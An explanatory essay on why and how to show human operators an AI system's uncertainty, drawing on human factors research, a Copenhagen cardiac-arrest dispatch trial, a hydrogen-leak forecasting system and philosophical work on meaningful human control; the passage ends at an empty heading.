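# Showing Operators How Uncertain an AI System Is: Transparency, Situation Awareness and Meaningful Human Control

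## Situation awareness, automation and the meaning of transparency

An operator is a person who supervises, uses or can override an automated system, such as a pilot with an autopilot, a controller in a power plant or a doctor with diagnostic software. Employers and regulators count on operators to notice when the system goes wrong and to step in. Operators can do this only if they have some idea of when the system is likely to be wrong. One way to give them that idea is to display the system's uncertainty, for example as a probability or as a warning that the present case is unlike the training data. Whether such displays work is mostly a question for human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. The field was studying pilots and control rooms long before machine learning arrived.

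When someone phones about a relative who has collapsed, an emergency dispatcher must work out from the conversation whether the heart has stopped and, if so, talk the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, gave dispatchers in Copenhagen a machine-learning model that processed the speech on each call and computed a probability of cardiac arrest for every second of conversation. Once the probability passed a preset threshold, the dispatcher's main screen showed a conspicuous alert, but never the probability itself. The dispatcher could ignore the alert or heed it by immediately sending an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle.

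The researchers suppressed the alert for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random. Among the calls that turned out to be real arrests, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%), and dispatchers who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The alert did not make dispatchers faster either, although it appeared about 20 seconds before they reached the same conclusion themselves. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests despite a correct alert on the screen.

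Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were right, which sounds like the record of a bad model. It was a good one. It caught 85.0% of arrests, against 77.5% for the dispatchers, and it correctly passed over 97.4% of the other calls. The trouble is that cardiac arrests are rare: 1,110 in the 169,049 calls that the model processed. Catching 85% of 1,110 arrests yields about 940 true alerts, while a 2.6% error rate on the remaining 168,000 calls yields about 4,400 false ones. A dispatcher who had learned that four alerts in five were false had a reason to discount the next one, and had nothing on the screen to separate a call just over the threshold from a call far above it. (Blanket obedience might still have been the better policy. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that it would have caught 54 more arrests for a 2.7% rise in ambulance dispatches.)

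Nobody has established why the dispatchers held back. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, suspects poor training, the many false alerts and a lack of trust in a black box whose alerts they could not check. No dispatchers in the trial were shown the probability, so we cannot tell from it whether the number would have helped. There has also been little follow-up research. The 2026 systematic review *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* included only three studies on recognising arrests and activating the emergency response.

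### Situation awareness

The dispatchers had to keep track of the patient and the software at the same time. Human factors researchers call this kind of understanding situation awareness. The usual definition is Mica Endsley's, and the US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses her 1988 wording, which has three levels. Level 1 is "the perception of the elements in the environment" within some stretch of time and space, Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and Level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

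A dispatcher who hears that the patient is gasping has level 1 situation awareness. Understanding that gasping can be a sign of cardiac arrest is level 2, and foreseeing what will happen if nobody starts compressions is level 3. People can fail at any level, and a failure at one level usually impairs the levels above it.

The same scheme applies to the software. An operator can perceive that an alert has appeared, understand how much it means in the current call, and anticipate how the system will handle what comes next. The Copenhagen display showed only that an alert had appeared, so the dispatcher had to guess the rest.

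There is decent evidence that situation awareness matters for performance. A meta-analysis by Endsley, cited by the National Academies, found 47 studies in which it predicted performance in military operations, aviation and other fields. As reported, though, that figure does not include how many studies looked for a link and found none. Another meta-analysis by Endsley, of 37 studies, is more directly relevant to supervision. It found that people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. Operators who have lost track of the situation often do not know it, so they have no reason to look more closely.

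### Out of the loop

Automation tends to erode operators' situation awareness. An operator is "out of the loop" when they have lost track of the situation because the automation was doing the work. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) attributes this loss to a combination of poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency, and the disengagement that comes from watching a task instead of performing it.

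The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. It begins with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate their role. Such designers automate whatever they can. The operator's remaining jobs are mostly to watch the automation and to take over when it fails, and both turn out to be harder than the work that was automated.

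Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge described how an experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be more skilled than a novice, and will usually have to take control when something is already wrong. Taking over also requires a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

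Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, which leaves the problem of who will notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

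Bainbridge also saw a deeper difficulty: a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is deciding well. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a recent restatement, points out that hiring unskilled monitors would be a mistake because they would not know what to look for and would be useless if they had to take over. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

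A display of uncertainty partly addresses the impossible task of checking every decision, because an operator might still check the few that the system marks as doubtful. But the display is itself an automatic monitor, so Bainbridge's question of who notices when an alarm fails applies to it too. If the system is wrong but reports low uncertainty, the display will direct the operator's attention to other decisions.

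Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, summarized three decades of such findings as the "automation conundrum". As designers add automation to a system and make it more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less aware of the situation and less able to take over when they must. Reliability contributes to this because operators who have repeatedly seen a system work have little reason to keep watching it.

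More reliable automation can still be safer overall, despite the conundrum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system fails once in 100 uses and its alert operator catches nine failures in ten, so one use in 1,000 ends badly. If a replacement fails once in 1,000 uses but its less alert operator catches only half of the failures, one use in 2,000 ends badly. The replacement is ten times as reliable but only halves the bad outcomes, because each failure is five times as likely to go uncaught. The real rates vary from task to task, and the conundrum is a generalisation about the direction of the effect, not its size.

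### What machine learning adds

Endsley returned to Bainbridge's theme in 2023 with five ironies of artificial intelligence. The first, that AI is "still not that intelligent", is out of date. It was based on the ChatGPT of early 2023, which Endsley described as rephrasing stored information and predicting likely words, and AI has become much more capable since then. The rest of the argument does not depend on AI systems being weak, and some of it gets stronger as they improve, because of the conundrum.

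One problem is that the logic of a learned system is opaque. Operators predict what a machine will do using a mental model, their internal picture of how it works. With conventional automation, they could in principle learn the rules, though pilots often struggled to do so. A neural network has no list of rules to learn, and even its developers may not know which features of a situation drive its output. Operators therefore have to build their mental model from experience, and Endsley reports that this model is often wrong.

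Operators' mental models of the system also go out of date. Developers retrain and update these systems, and some systems keep learning in use, so a weakness an operator has learned to allow for may disappear while another appears. The operator may not know that anything has changed. Refresher training helps only when it is held, whereas a display that reflects the system's current state can keep up with the changes.

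Fluent language also makes information harder to judge. People rely partly on cues such as where information comes from, how recent it is, whether other data contradict it and how noisy it looks. A chatbot's smooth prose removes most of these cues. Sound and unsound statements appear in the same confident tone, perhaps within one sentence, so readers lose the variation that would normally prompt them to look again. Endsley objected to the presentation as much as the accuracy, so making a chatbot more accurate does not fully address the objection. If errors become rarer but look like everything else, they may well become harder to find.

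Endsley adds that people tend to anchor on the machine's recommendation and look for evidence around it, rather than forming a separate judgement and then comparing the two. A human supervisor's second opinion is therefore less independent than it appears.

### Transparency and explainability

The usual remedy is transparency, a word with several meanings. The National Academies distinguish display transparency, which gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the AI system is doing, from explainability, which looks back at the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. A fuller definition of transparency also includes showing, during use, why the system is acting, what it will do next and how sure it is, whereas explanations usually come afterwards.

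An explanation of a cardiac-arrest alert might list the caller's phrases that raised the probability. A dispatcher with a frightened caller on the line has no time to weigh such a list, but can read a probability at a glance. The list could be valuable in a training session the next day, when it would improve the dispatcher's mental model. Hildt mentions a proposal to add explanations to the Copenhagen tool to raise trust and compliance, but compliance is a doubtful goal because four in five alerts were false and dispatchers had no way to tell which.

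The National Academies also record the opposing view that real-time display is not the answer, because people in demanding military settings will have no attention to spare for assessing an AI system while they work. They would have to rely instead on briefings beforehand and reviews afterwards.

*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) distinguishes the terms differently. It defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it, and it counts a statement of how certain the system is as a type of explanation. Under the National Academies' distinction, the same statement is transparency if it is on the screen when the operator decides, and this timing matters more to the operator than which term is used.

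More confusingly, "transparent" can also mean invisible. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, note that in some debates a transparent device is one that people see through, as they look through a window without noticing the glass. Engineers of computer networks and remotely operated machinery use the word this way. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a study for the nuclear industry, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call this "seeing-through" transparency. They contrast it with the "seeing-into" transparency of human factors, where the operator can observe how the automation works. To avoid the confusion, they prefer an older word, "apparency", for the seeing-into sense.

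Seeing-through design works well for electronic stability control, which silently corrects a car's loss of traction and saves thousands of lives a year. Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers what it is doing. The same approach failed in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers hid a flight-control function from pilots because they assumed pilots would never have to deal with it. Hiding the automation relies on nobody needing to step in. At the other extreme, Skraaning and colleagues expect that a radical seeing-into design would almost certainly overload operators. Displaying uncertainty is a more limited option that lets operators see into the system at one well-chosen point.

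### Accepting and rejecting advice

That point has to concern the individual case. Reliability is the share of all cases that a system gets right, while confidence information is the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be right in each case. The Copenhagen model classified about 97% of all calls correctly, and 17.8% of its alerts were right. Both figures are useful, but an operator can't use them to tell whether the alert now on the screen is more likely to be right than yesterday's. The model's per-second probability could have shown this if it was calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the calls given a 60% probability really were cardiac arrests.

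Judging whether such information helps requires a way of counting. A decision aid is a system that recommends an option, which a person may accept or reject. Suppose that one gives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80 of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 72 | 8 (under-reliance) | 80 |
| Advice incorrect | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 | 20 |

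Over-reliance, which human factors researchers call misuse, is accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance, which they call disuse, is rejecting the output when it is right. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, here 72 of 80, or 90%. The correct rejection rate is the share of incorrect advice that the operator rejects, here 8 of 20, or 40%.

Because the questions have only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice produces a right decision. The operator and the aid together therefore get 72 plus 8, or 80, decisions right, the same number the aid would get right alone. Suppose a warning about the aid's fallibility makes the operator more suspicious of all its advice. The correct rejection rate rises to 60%, so the operator catches 12 errors instead of 8, but the hit rate drops to 80%, so the operator accepts only 64 pieces of good advice.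 The total falls to 76, which means decisions have got worse even though over-reliance has gone down. To improve decisions, a display has to help the operator tell good advice from bad, which general caution does not do.

A high hit rate can also mislead by hiding how little the advice contributed. If recognising a flagged arrest counts as accepting the alert, the Copenhagen dispatchers had a hit rate of 93%, but a comparison group of their colleagues recognised almost as many arrests without alerts.

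The two main reasons for keeping a person in charge of a machine are accuracy and meaningful human control. Under meaningful human control, people's reasons can shape what the system does, and someone can fairly be held responsible for the result.

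## What an operator needs to know about a system's uncertainty

Suppose the Copenhagen dispatchers had seen that the probability behind an alert was 60%. They couldn't have known how to respond from that figure alone, because the best response depends on why the probability is low. If the phone line was bad, a dispatcher could ask the caller to repeat something. If the caller's description fitted both a faint and a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher could ask how the patient is breathing. If few calls in the training data resembled this one, it would be better to disregard the software.

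Several groups of researchers have tried to specify what an operator needs to know about a system's uncertainty beyond a single number. They have done this mostly by reasoning from the decisions the operator has to make or from the points where the system can go wrong. Their models are a good source of ideas for displays, but only weak evidence that any particular display works.

### Four places where uncertainty enters

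The National Academies draw on a 2012 model by Endsley and Jones, in which uncertainty arises at each of the three levels of situation awareness and again when the operator chooses what to do.

At level 1, uncertainty comes from the data. Readings can be missing, stale, noisy or ambiguous, sources can conflict, and sensors can be unreliable. If the system shows which reading is suspect, rather than only lowering an overall score, the operator can often respond straight away, for example by consulting another source or waiting for the next update.

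The system then combines the data and sorts the result into a category, which introduces comprehension uncertainty. This can be large even when every reading is good, because the same evidence may fit two categories. The operator can look for a fact that would distinguish between them, and may already know it from a source the system can't access. Knowing the second most likely category helps the operator do this more than a more precise score for the first.

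Projection uncertainty is uncertainty about forecasts. A forecast depends on an estimate of the current situation and a model of how it will change, so errors in either can carry into the forecast. An operator facing a wide range of possible futures can prepare for the worse ones, choose an action that is easy to reverse, or check again sooner.

Decision uncertainty is doubt about whether the chosen action will bring the desired result. A doctor can be sure of a diagnosis but unsure of the treatment. Conversely, a dispatcher who puts the chance of cardiac arrest at only 30% may have no doubt about sending an ambulance, because a wasted trip is so much less serious than a death. Uncertainty about the situation matters to an operator only if resolving it could change what they do, which is a good reason to start from the decision when choosing what to display.

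The committee behind the National Academies report compiled a table of the information that published accounts of transparency call for, and uncertainty is one entry. The table also covers the system's current state and mode, its goals, plans and progress, the reasons for its behaviour, and how well it can handle present and upcoming situations. Some accounts add the system's track record and the raw data that went into an assessment, so that the operator can spot a bias or a gap. These are proposals, and the committee concluded that researchers still need to find out which items are most valuable in real time.

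### The SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, adapted Endsley's three levels of what a person has to understand about a situation. Their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model describes what an interface has to disclose so that a person can understand an agent, meaning a robot or a piece of planning software that pursues goals with some independence. The work came from the US Army Research Laboratory, and its examples are military.

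Level 1 of the SAT model covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 explains why, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, including the likelihood of success and any uncertainty in the forecast. A robot carrying supplies for a squad of soldiers might show that it is heading for a rally point (level 1), that it is detouring around an obstacle (level 2), and that it will probably arrive in ten to fifteen minutes (level 3).

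The levels of the SAT model can stand alone, unlike those in Endsley's scheme, where each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning.

The SAT model puts uncertainty at level 3 because forecasts depend on things nobody knows precisely. This is too narrow if Endsley and Jones are right that uncertainty enters everywhere, and people who use the model have not confined uncertainty to that level. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of work with the model, describes a display for a supply-carrying robot that showed uncertainty as halos around the icons for what the robot had perceived nearby, which is level 1 information. Some later experimenters separated uncertainty from the rest of level 3 and labelled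 it "+U" to test its effect separately. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, by Holder, Huang and colleagues, describes an adaptation for an AI assistant to cybersecurity analysts, whose designers listed the uncertainties in its data, its assessments and its predictions. It makes more sense to treat uncertainty as a property of every item on the display than as one item among the forecasts.

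Chen and colleagues expected transparency to reduce trust in an unreliable agent, because people would see more of how it works. The 2018 review adds that revealing uncertainty can increase trust in a less reliable agent, because operators learn that it can detect its own limits. The two claims are compatible if we separate trust in a recommendation from trust in the warning attached to it. An operator can rightly reject a route marked "low confidence" while relying heavily on the marking. But this reliance makes a missing warning more dangerous, because the operator will take its absence to mean that all is well.

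The 2014 report also considers how to present this information. People misjudge extreme probabilities, and the scale affects how large a change looks. Going from 95% to 99% seems a small improvement, but the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1, and failures drop from one in 20 to one in 100. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities, along with special training, though they admit that the literature is "anything but clear" on the best format. They also advise presenting military outcomes as chances of success, because people take more risks when they are thinking about losses. This advice is harder to accept as a neutral design rule, because if the wording changes the choice, whoever picks the wording has some influence over a decision that is supposed to be the operator's.

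### The surroundings and the operator

An agent can work as intended and still perform badly because of where it is. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, gives the example of a search-and-rescue robot whose sensors are less able to detect signs of life when it is in mountains. An operator who learns this in time can send a different machine or a human search party, or let the robot continue and put less weight on its failure to find anyone. In another of Lyons's examples, hostile forces push a robot up to an altitude where its sensors work less well.

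Lyons's model for human-robot interaction has four parts that describe the robot to the human: its purpose, its task, its method of analysis and its environment. The task part, which includes progress, helps the operator interpret the robot's behavior. A robot hovering over one spot is behaving normally if it is checking a victim for signs of life, but probably has a fault if it is supposed to be flying home. Knowing the method of analysis helps the operator judge the robot's confidence. Suppose a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors, and the operator hears that someone has tampered with the ground sensors. The robot may be unable to detect this, and would then report its usual confidence. An operator who knows which data it uses can work out that this confidence is too high.

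Two further parts of the model concern the human. The robot should show how it understands the division of labour, and what it has inferred about the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue. Lyons imagines a robot that offers to take on more when its operator is overloaded, or even takes control when fatigue creates a danger. But "overloaded" and "tired" are also classifications that can be wrong, so they add another source of uncertainty. A driver whose car is about to take control because it has classified them as falling asleep would have good reason to ask how certain that classification is.

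Showing everything on these lists would overload the operator. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, warn that irrelevant information can make a team of people and machines perform worse by confusing the people or adding to their workload. They call the SAT model agent-centric because its categories come from attributes of the agent. Their own framework also has three levels (what the system did, why, and what it would do next or in a similar case), but the designer chooses what to include in each by asking what a particular person needs for a particular task. A technician maintaining the search-and-rescue robot might need every sensor's error rate, while the person directing the search needs to know whether "nobody found" means that nobody is there.

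### What explanations leave out

Explanations are often the first remedy people suggest for opaque AI. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, argue that users also need uncertainty estimates to see what a model has not learned, because explanations show only what it has. They consider a military coalition whose analysts must use partner countries' AI tools without time to learn from experience where each tool fails, and so have to judge each output as it comes.

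Tomsett and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that identifies enemy vehicles. It labels one vehicle, and the explanation shows that it relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints the same patterns on different vehicles, and concludes that the label may be wrong. A confidence score might not have helped, because a model that has learned a bad rule can apply it with high confidence. Then a vehicle appears in a pattern that was not in the training data. The explanation may now be meaningless, because the model is fitting the image into categories it learned from quite different images. A high uncertainty estimate would alert the analyst to ignore both the label and the explanation. Tomsett and colleagues call the scenario "somewhat contrived", and it shows only that explanations and uncertainty estimates can each reveal an error that the other does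 not.

The uncertainty in the second case is epistemic, meaning that it comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more training data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the world and would remain even with more data. For example, a blurred photograph of a familiar vehicle might fit two types equally well, no matter how many such photographs the model had been trained on.

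One probability can't express both kinds. Kaplan, Cerutti and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML*, use a formalism called subjective logic, which keeps a separate figure for lack of evidence. If there are K possible categories and N relevant past cases, the uncertainty is K / (N + K). Take two categories. With 50 past cases of each, the probability of either is 50% and the uncertainty is 2/102, or about 2%. With one case of each, the probability is still 50%, but the uncertainty is 2/4, or 50%. With no cases at all the probability stays at 50% and the uncertainty is 100%. (A neural network has no such tally to consult and has to estimate the amount of relevant evidence, which is much harder.)

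When the evidence is plentiful but evenly split, the system can do no more with this kind of input, so the operator needs a different kind, perhaps from a second sensor or another angle. When there is hardly any evidence, the operator should rely on their own judgement. Kaplan and colleagues therefore want a system to report the source of its uncertainty as well as the amount. Tomsett and colleagues would also have the system distinguish an input with one unfamiliar feature from an input that combines familiar features in a new way, but they note that research on such explanations had only recently begun.

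### A hydrogen leak on a ship

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin's system, described in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (October 2026), shows how the four kinds of uncertainty might look on one screen. They designed it for control rooms that oversee ships refuelling with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen has no colour or smell, and it can ignite once it makes up 4% of the air. An independent emergency shutdown cuts off the flow automatically when sensors detect that level. Shutdowns are costly, so operators want to act earlier. But existing sensors show only the current concentration, and a detailed physical simulation takes hours.

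The AI system produces a forecast in seconds. During the first ten seconds of a leak, seven small neural networks use readings from 29 sensors to estimate how fast the gas is escaping. A second model uses the average of these estimates to predict how the gas will spread, including in places that have no sensor.

| Where uncertainty enters | What the operator would see | What the operator could do |
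|---|---|---|
| Data | A flag when a sensor drops out, sticks at one value or sends malformed readings | Discount that sensor and check the others |
| Comprehension | The estimated leak rate, flagged when the seven networks disagree | Treat the rate, and any forecast that uses it, as unreliable |
| Projection | A map of predicted concentrations and a map of confidence | Look for places where the range reaches 4% |
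| Decision | One of three zones: below the limit, approaching it or reaching it | Keep monitoring, or slow the fuelling, ventilate or turn on sprinklers; the shutdown is automatic |

An operator would need more than the confidence map. The second model treats the estimated leak rate as exact, so its map shows how certain the forecast would be if that rate were right. Only the disagreement flag shows uncertainty about the rate itself. In tests, the forecast's average error was 1.8 percentage points with the true leak rate and 2.5 points with the estimate. Flehmig and colleagues consider the increase acceptable, but an error of 2.5 points is large against a limit of 4%.

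During tuning, one version of the forecasting model had smaller average errors, but its 95% ranges often missed the true concentration in larger leaks. The researchers chose a version with wider ranges, reasoning that an operator who sees a narrow but wrong range will trust the model when they should not. In the final tests, the 95% ranges contained 99% of the measurements.

Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to act conservatively when uncertainty is high, which here means triggering a preventive measure. This is sound advice for safety, because unneeded ventilation does little harm and the automatic shutdown still works if the operator gets it wrong. But operators who followed the advice to the letter might be intervening most of the time. The 95% ranges were on average about 13 points wide, and the average measured concentration in the test data was 10%. A symmetrical range of that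 width around 10% would run from 3.6% to 16.4%, so even a forecast well above the limit would have a range that just reached safe levels, and many forecasts below the limit would have ranges that included dangerous ones. Operators who had to intervene that often might start to discount the warnings, as the Copenhagen dispatchers had reason to do.

The system addresses decision uncertainty the least. The three zones indicate when the operator should act, but the system can't estimate whether ventilation or sprinklers would keep the gas below 4%. Its training data included no such measures, and adding them would mean extending the model. The system is a proof of concept. Flehmig and colleagues trained and tested it on 32 real and simulated releases in a simple open-ended channel, and no operators have used it during a leak.

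### Before, during or after

Researchers also disagree about when operators should get this information. Endsley favours real-time display, because training goes out of date as a system changes. Miller objected in 2021 that busy military operators have no attention to spare, and would instead provide the information in training, planning and debriefings. The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute, but called for research on when to provide each kind of information and whether a display should show it continuously, in sequence or on request.

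Much of the disagreement goes away if we ask how quickly each fact changes. A robot's sensors work badly in mountains on every mission, so an operator can learn this in advance, when there is time to absorb it. But a briefing can't cover whether seven networks agree about the present leak. A display can also require very little attention. For operators who lack the training to interpret uncertainty estimates, Flehmig and colleagues suggest a simple flag on any prediction that falls in a region of high uncertainty.

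Training does not always help operators understand a system's uncertainty either. Holder and colleagues, writing as practitioners, observe that the developer's trainers often use data perfected for demonstrations, which shows what the system does especially well. They recommend training people with real data from their own site and letting them experience the system's failures before they encounter them at work. An operator who has seen only clean demonstrations may not know how to interpret a low-confidence flag.

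Some limits that developers know about in advance are still hard to teach in a useful way. The hydrogen system, for example, badly underestimates leaks of more than about one gram per second. A briefing could easily include that fact, but an operator in the control room has the system's estimate, not the true size of the leak. In a large leak that estimate will be too small, so the operator has no clear sign that the limit applies.

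### Outside the system's limits

Operators most need a warning when the system is in conditions it can't handle, but that is when it is least able to give one. The National Academies single out this problem for research, especially where a system can't detect that it is at or near its limits.

If a pipe released 1.2 grams of hydrogen per second, the first stage would probably report a much smaller leak. If the forecasting model received the true rate, it would widen its ranges, because its training data included few leaks that large. If it received a moderate rate instead, which is better represented in that data, the map on the hydrogen display could look safer and more certain than it should. The seven networks might disagree, which would raise a flag, but they were all trained on the same few large leaks and could easily make the same error. Flehmig and colleagues include a component in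 their design that should detect unfamiliar inputs, but they leave building it to future work.

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are meant to catch such cases. Several methods can produce these estimates, but checking them is harder. Tomsett and colleagues point out that when a system has little relevant evidence, its uncertainty estimate depends mostly on assumptions its developers made beforehand. Developers can test the estimates on unusual cases they have thought of, but the new camouflage pattern was a problem because nobody had thought of it.

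Some protection therefore has to come from outside the model. An operator may know something the system has no access to, like the analyst who knew about the paint or the robot operator who heard about the tampering. They can use that knowledge only if they also know what data the system relies on and what conditions its developers trained it for. Protection can also come from a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model. The ship's emergency shutdown compares sensor readings with a fixed limit, so it works the same way in a strange leak as in a familiar one. But it can't give the operator an early warning, because it acts only after the gas has reached the level at which it can burn.

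## Why control over an AI system depends on knowing its limits

So far the argument for showing uncertainty has been the practical one that operators might use it to catch errors. A second argument, built mostly from the work of philosophers, is about fairness. If an operator has no way of knowing that a machine may be wrong, it seems unfair to hold them responsible when it is. This argument does not depend on decisions becoming more accurate, but it has gaps, some of which only evidence can fill.

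### From autonomous weapons to the responsibility gap

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has launched it. Critics worried that such weapons could not tell civilians from combatants, and some held that letting a machine decide who dies is wrong however well it works. They also asked who would be responsible if one killed civilians by mistake. The commander did not pick the target, the programmer may not have foreseen the situation, and there is no point in putting the weapon on trial. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap: a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions for blame, which are knowing enough about what was happening and having enough control over it. (Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist.)

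Article 36, a campaign group, answered with the principle that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Many governments and scholars took up the phrase, but few could say what it required. The word "meaningful" matters because a person can be present, and even press the button, without controlling anything important. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, borrow the example of an operator whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". This operator is in the loop and helps to cause the attack, but lacks the information and options to decide whether it should happen.

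### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their account on a theory of responsibility for ordinary actions that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. In that theory, people are responsible for what they do when they have guidance control, which has two conditions.

The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons. In a fair range of circumstances, an agent using it would recognise a strong reason to do something else and act on it. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help, accept that they ought to go out, and still be unable to. Their decision process does not respond to reasons well enough for us to blame them for not helping.

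The process must also be the person's own, meaning that they have taken responsibility for it. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but the reasons are someone else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, along with its operators, its designers and the rules they work under. They can do so because guidance control does not require the whole process to take place in one person's mind. They adapt its two conditions into tracking and tracing.

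Tracking means that the whole system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. A targeting system that correctly reports no children at a site still fails this condition if it would have reported the same with children there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, so the classifier was detecting snow and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

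Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may legitimately blame them for those effects. This person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the crash happens, but is responsible because they chose earlier to drink and drive.

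The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for using it. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses well but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is still a responsibility gap, because the people who know the limits are not the people who accept responsibility.

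### From responsibility to a confidence display

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not argue for displays of uncertainty, but one can extend their account into an argument for them:

1. When an AI system can do serious harm, someone should be fairly answerable for what it does.
2. Nobody is fairly answerable for a system unless they are in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have.
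3. Understanding what a system can do includes knowing when it is likely to fail.
4. A person whose job is to catch failures as they happen needs to know which cases are likely to be failures, as well as how common failures are.
5. The system's estimate of its own uncertainty can supply some of this knowledge, so the operator should see it.

Meaningful human control is meant to ensure that someone is answerable, and half of its tracing condition is that someone understands the system. Step 3 very nearly follows from these two requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves want commanders to have "a sound understanding of the function, capabilities, and limitations" of their weapons. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that such understanding could mean knowing how the system typically behaves or having expert knowledge of its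 inner logic, and that the framework deliberately leaves this open. Knowing when a system is likely to fail falls somewhere between the two and seems about right, since we hold drivers responsible without expecting them to understand hydraulics, provided they know that a car takes longer to stop on a wet road.

Step 4 needs two more premises. The first is that the answerable person also judges individual cases, which is true of an emergency dispatcher but not of a legislator. The second is that general knowledge of the system is not enough to identify its failures. If a robot's sensors work badly only in mountains, for example, a briefing can tell the operator when to expect failures.

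The last step needs the most support. It holds only if the uncertainty estimate is good enough to separate sound outputs from unsound ones, operators can read it and act on it in time, and showing it works better than alternatives such as stopping the system from acting when its uncertainty is high. These are empirical claims that a theory of responsibility cannot establish.

A hiring example that Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues shows how much can go wrong between steps 3 and 5. Herbert, an executive, rejects an applicant called April because a decision aid recommended it. The aid is biased against Black women, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to believe it has no such bias. He knows he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her, so Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly accountable for the discrimination.

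Herbert didn't know the system's limits, which fits the argument. But a confidence score might not have helped him. If the aid learned its bias from biased past decisions, April's rejection would fit that data well, and the aid could report it with high confidence. Herbert needed an audit of the aid's recommendations across many applicants, or an explanation that showed what had counted against April. A score for a single case can mark that case as ambiguous or unfamiliar, but it is a poor way to find out that a system is consistently wrong about a group of people.

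Tracking also supports the argument. Suppose a commander has decided not to attack unless it is almost certain that no civilians are present. A system that reports "no civilians" in the same way at 99% and at 60% cannot respond to this reason, while one that reports the probability lets the commander apply it. However, designers could also build the commander's threshold into the system, so that it holds fire below 99% without showing anyone the number. Tracking therefore requires uncertainty to affect what happens, but does not require anyone to see it. The cardiac-arrest software in Copenhagen had a hidden threshold like this, so the trade-off between missed arrests and false alerts reflected the judgement of whoever set it.

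In a remark about pilots, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come closest to stating a duty to show uncertainty. Airliners have collision-avoidance systems that can take over in a split second, so a pilot ought to check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the system will allow them to do what they should. More generally, operators have a duty to find out whether a system responds to the reasons that apply to them in the situation, and designers have a duty not to make this impossible or unduly difficult. A designer who has a good uncertainty estimate and hides it from the operator without a reason arguably breaches that duty.

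### Four properties for designers

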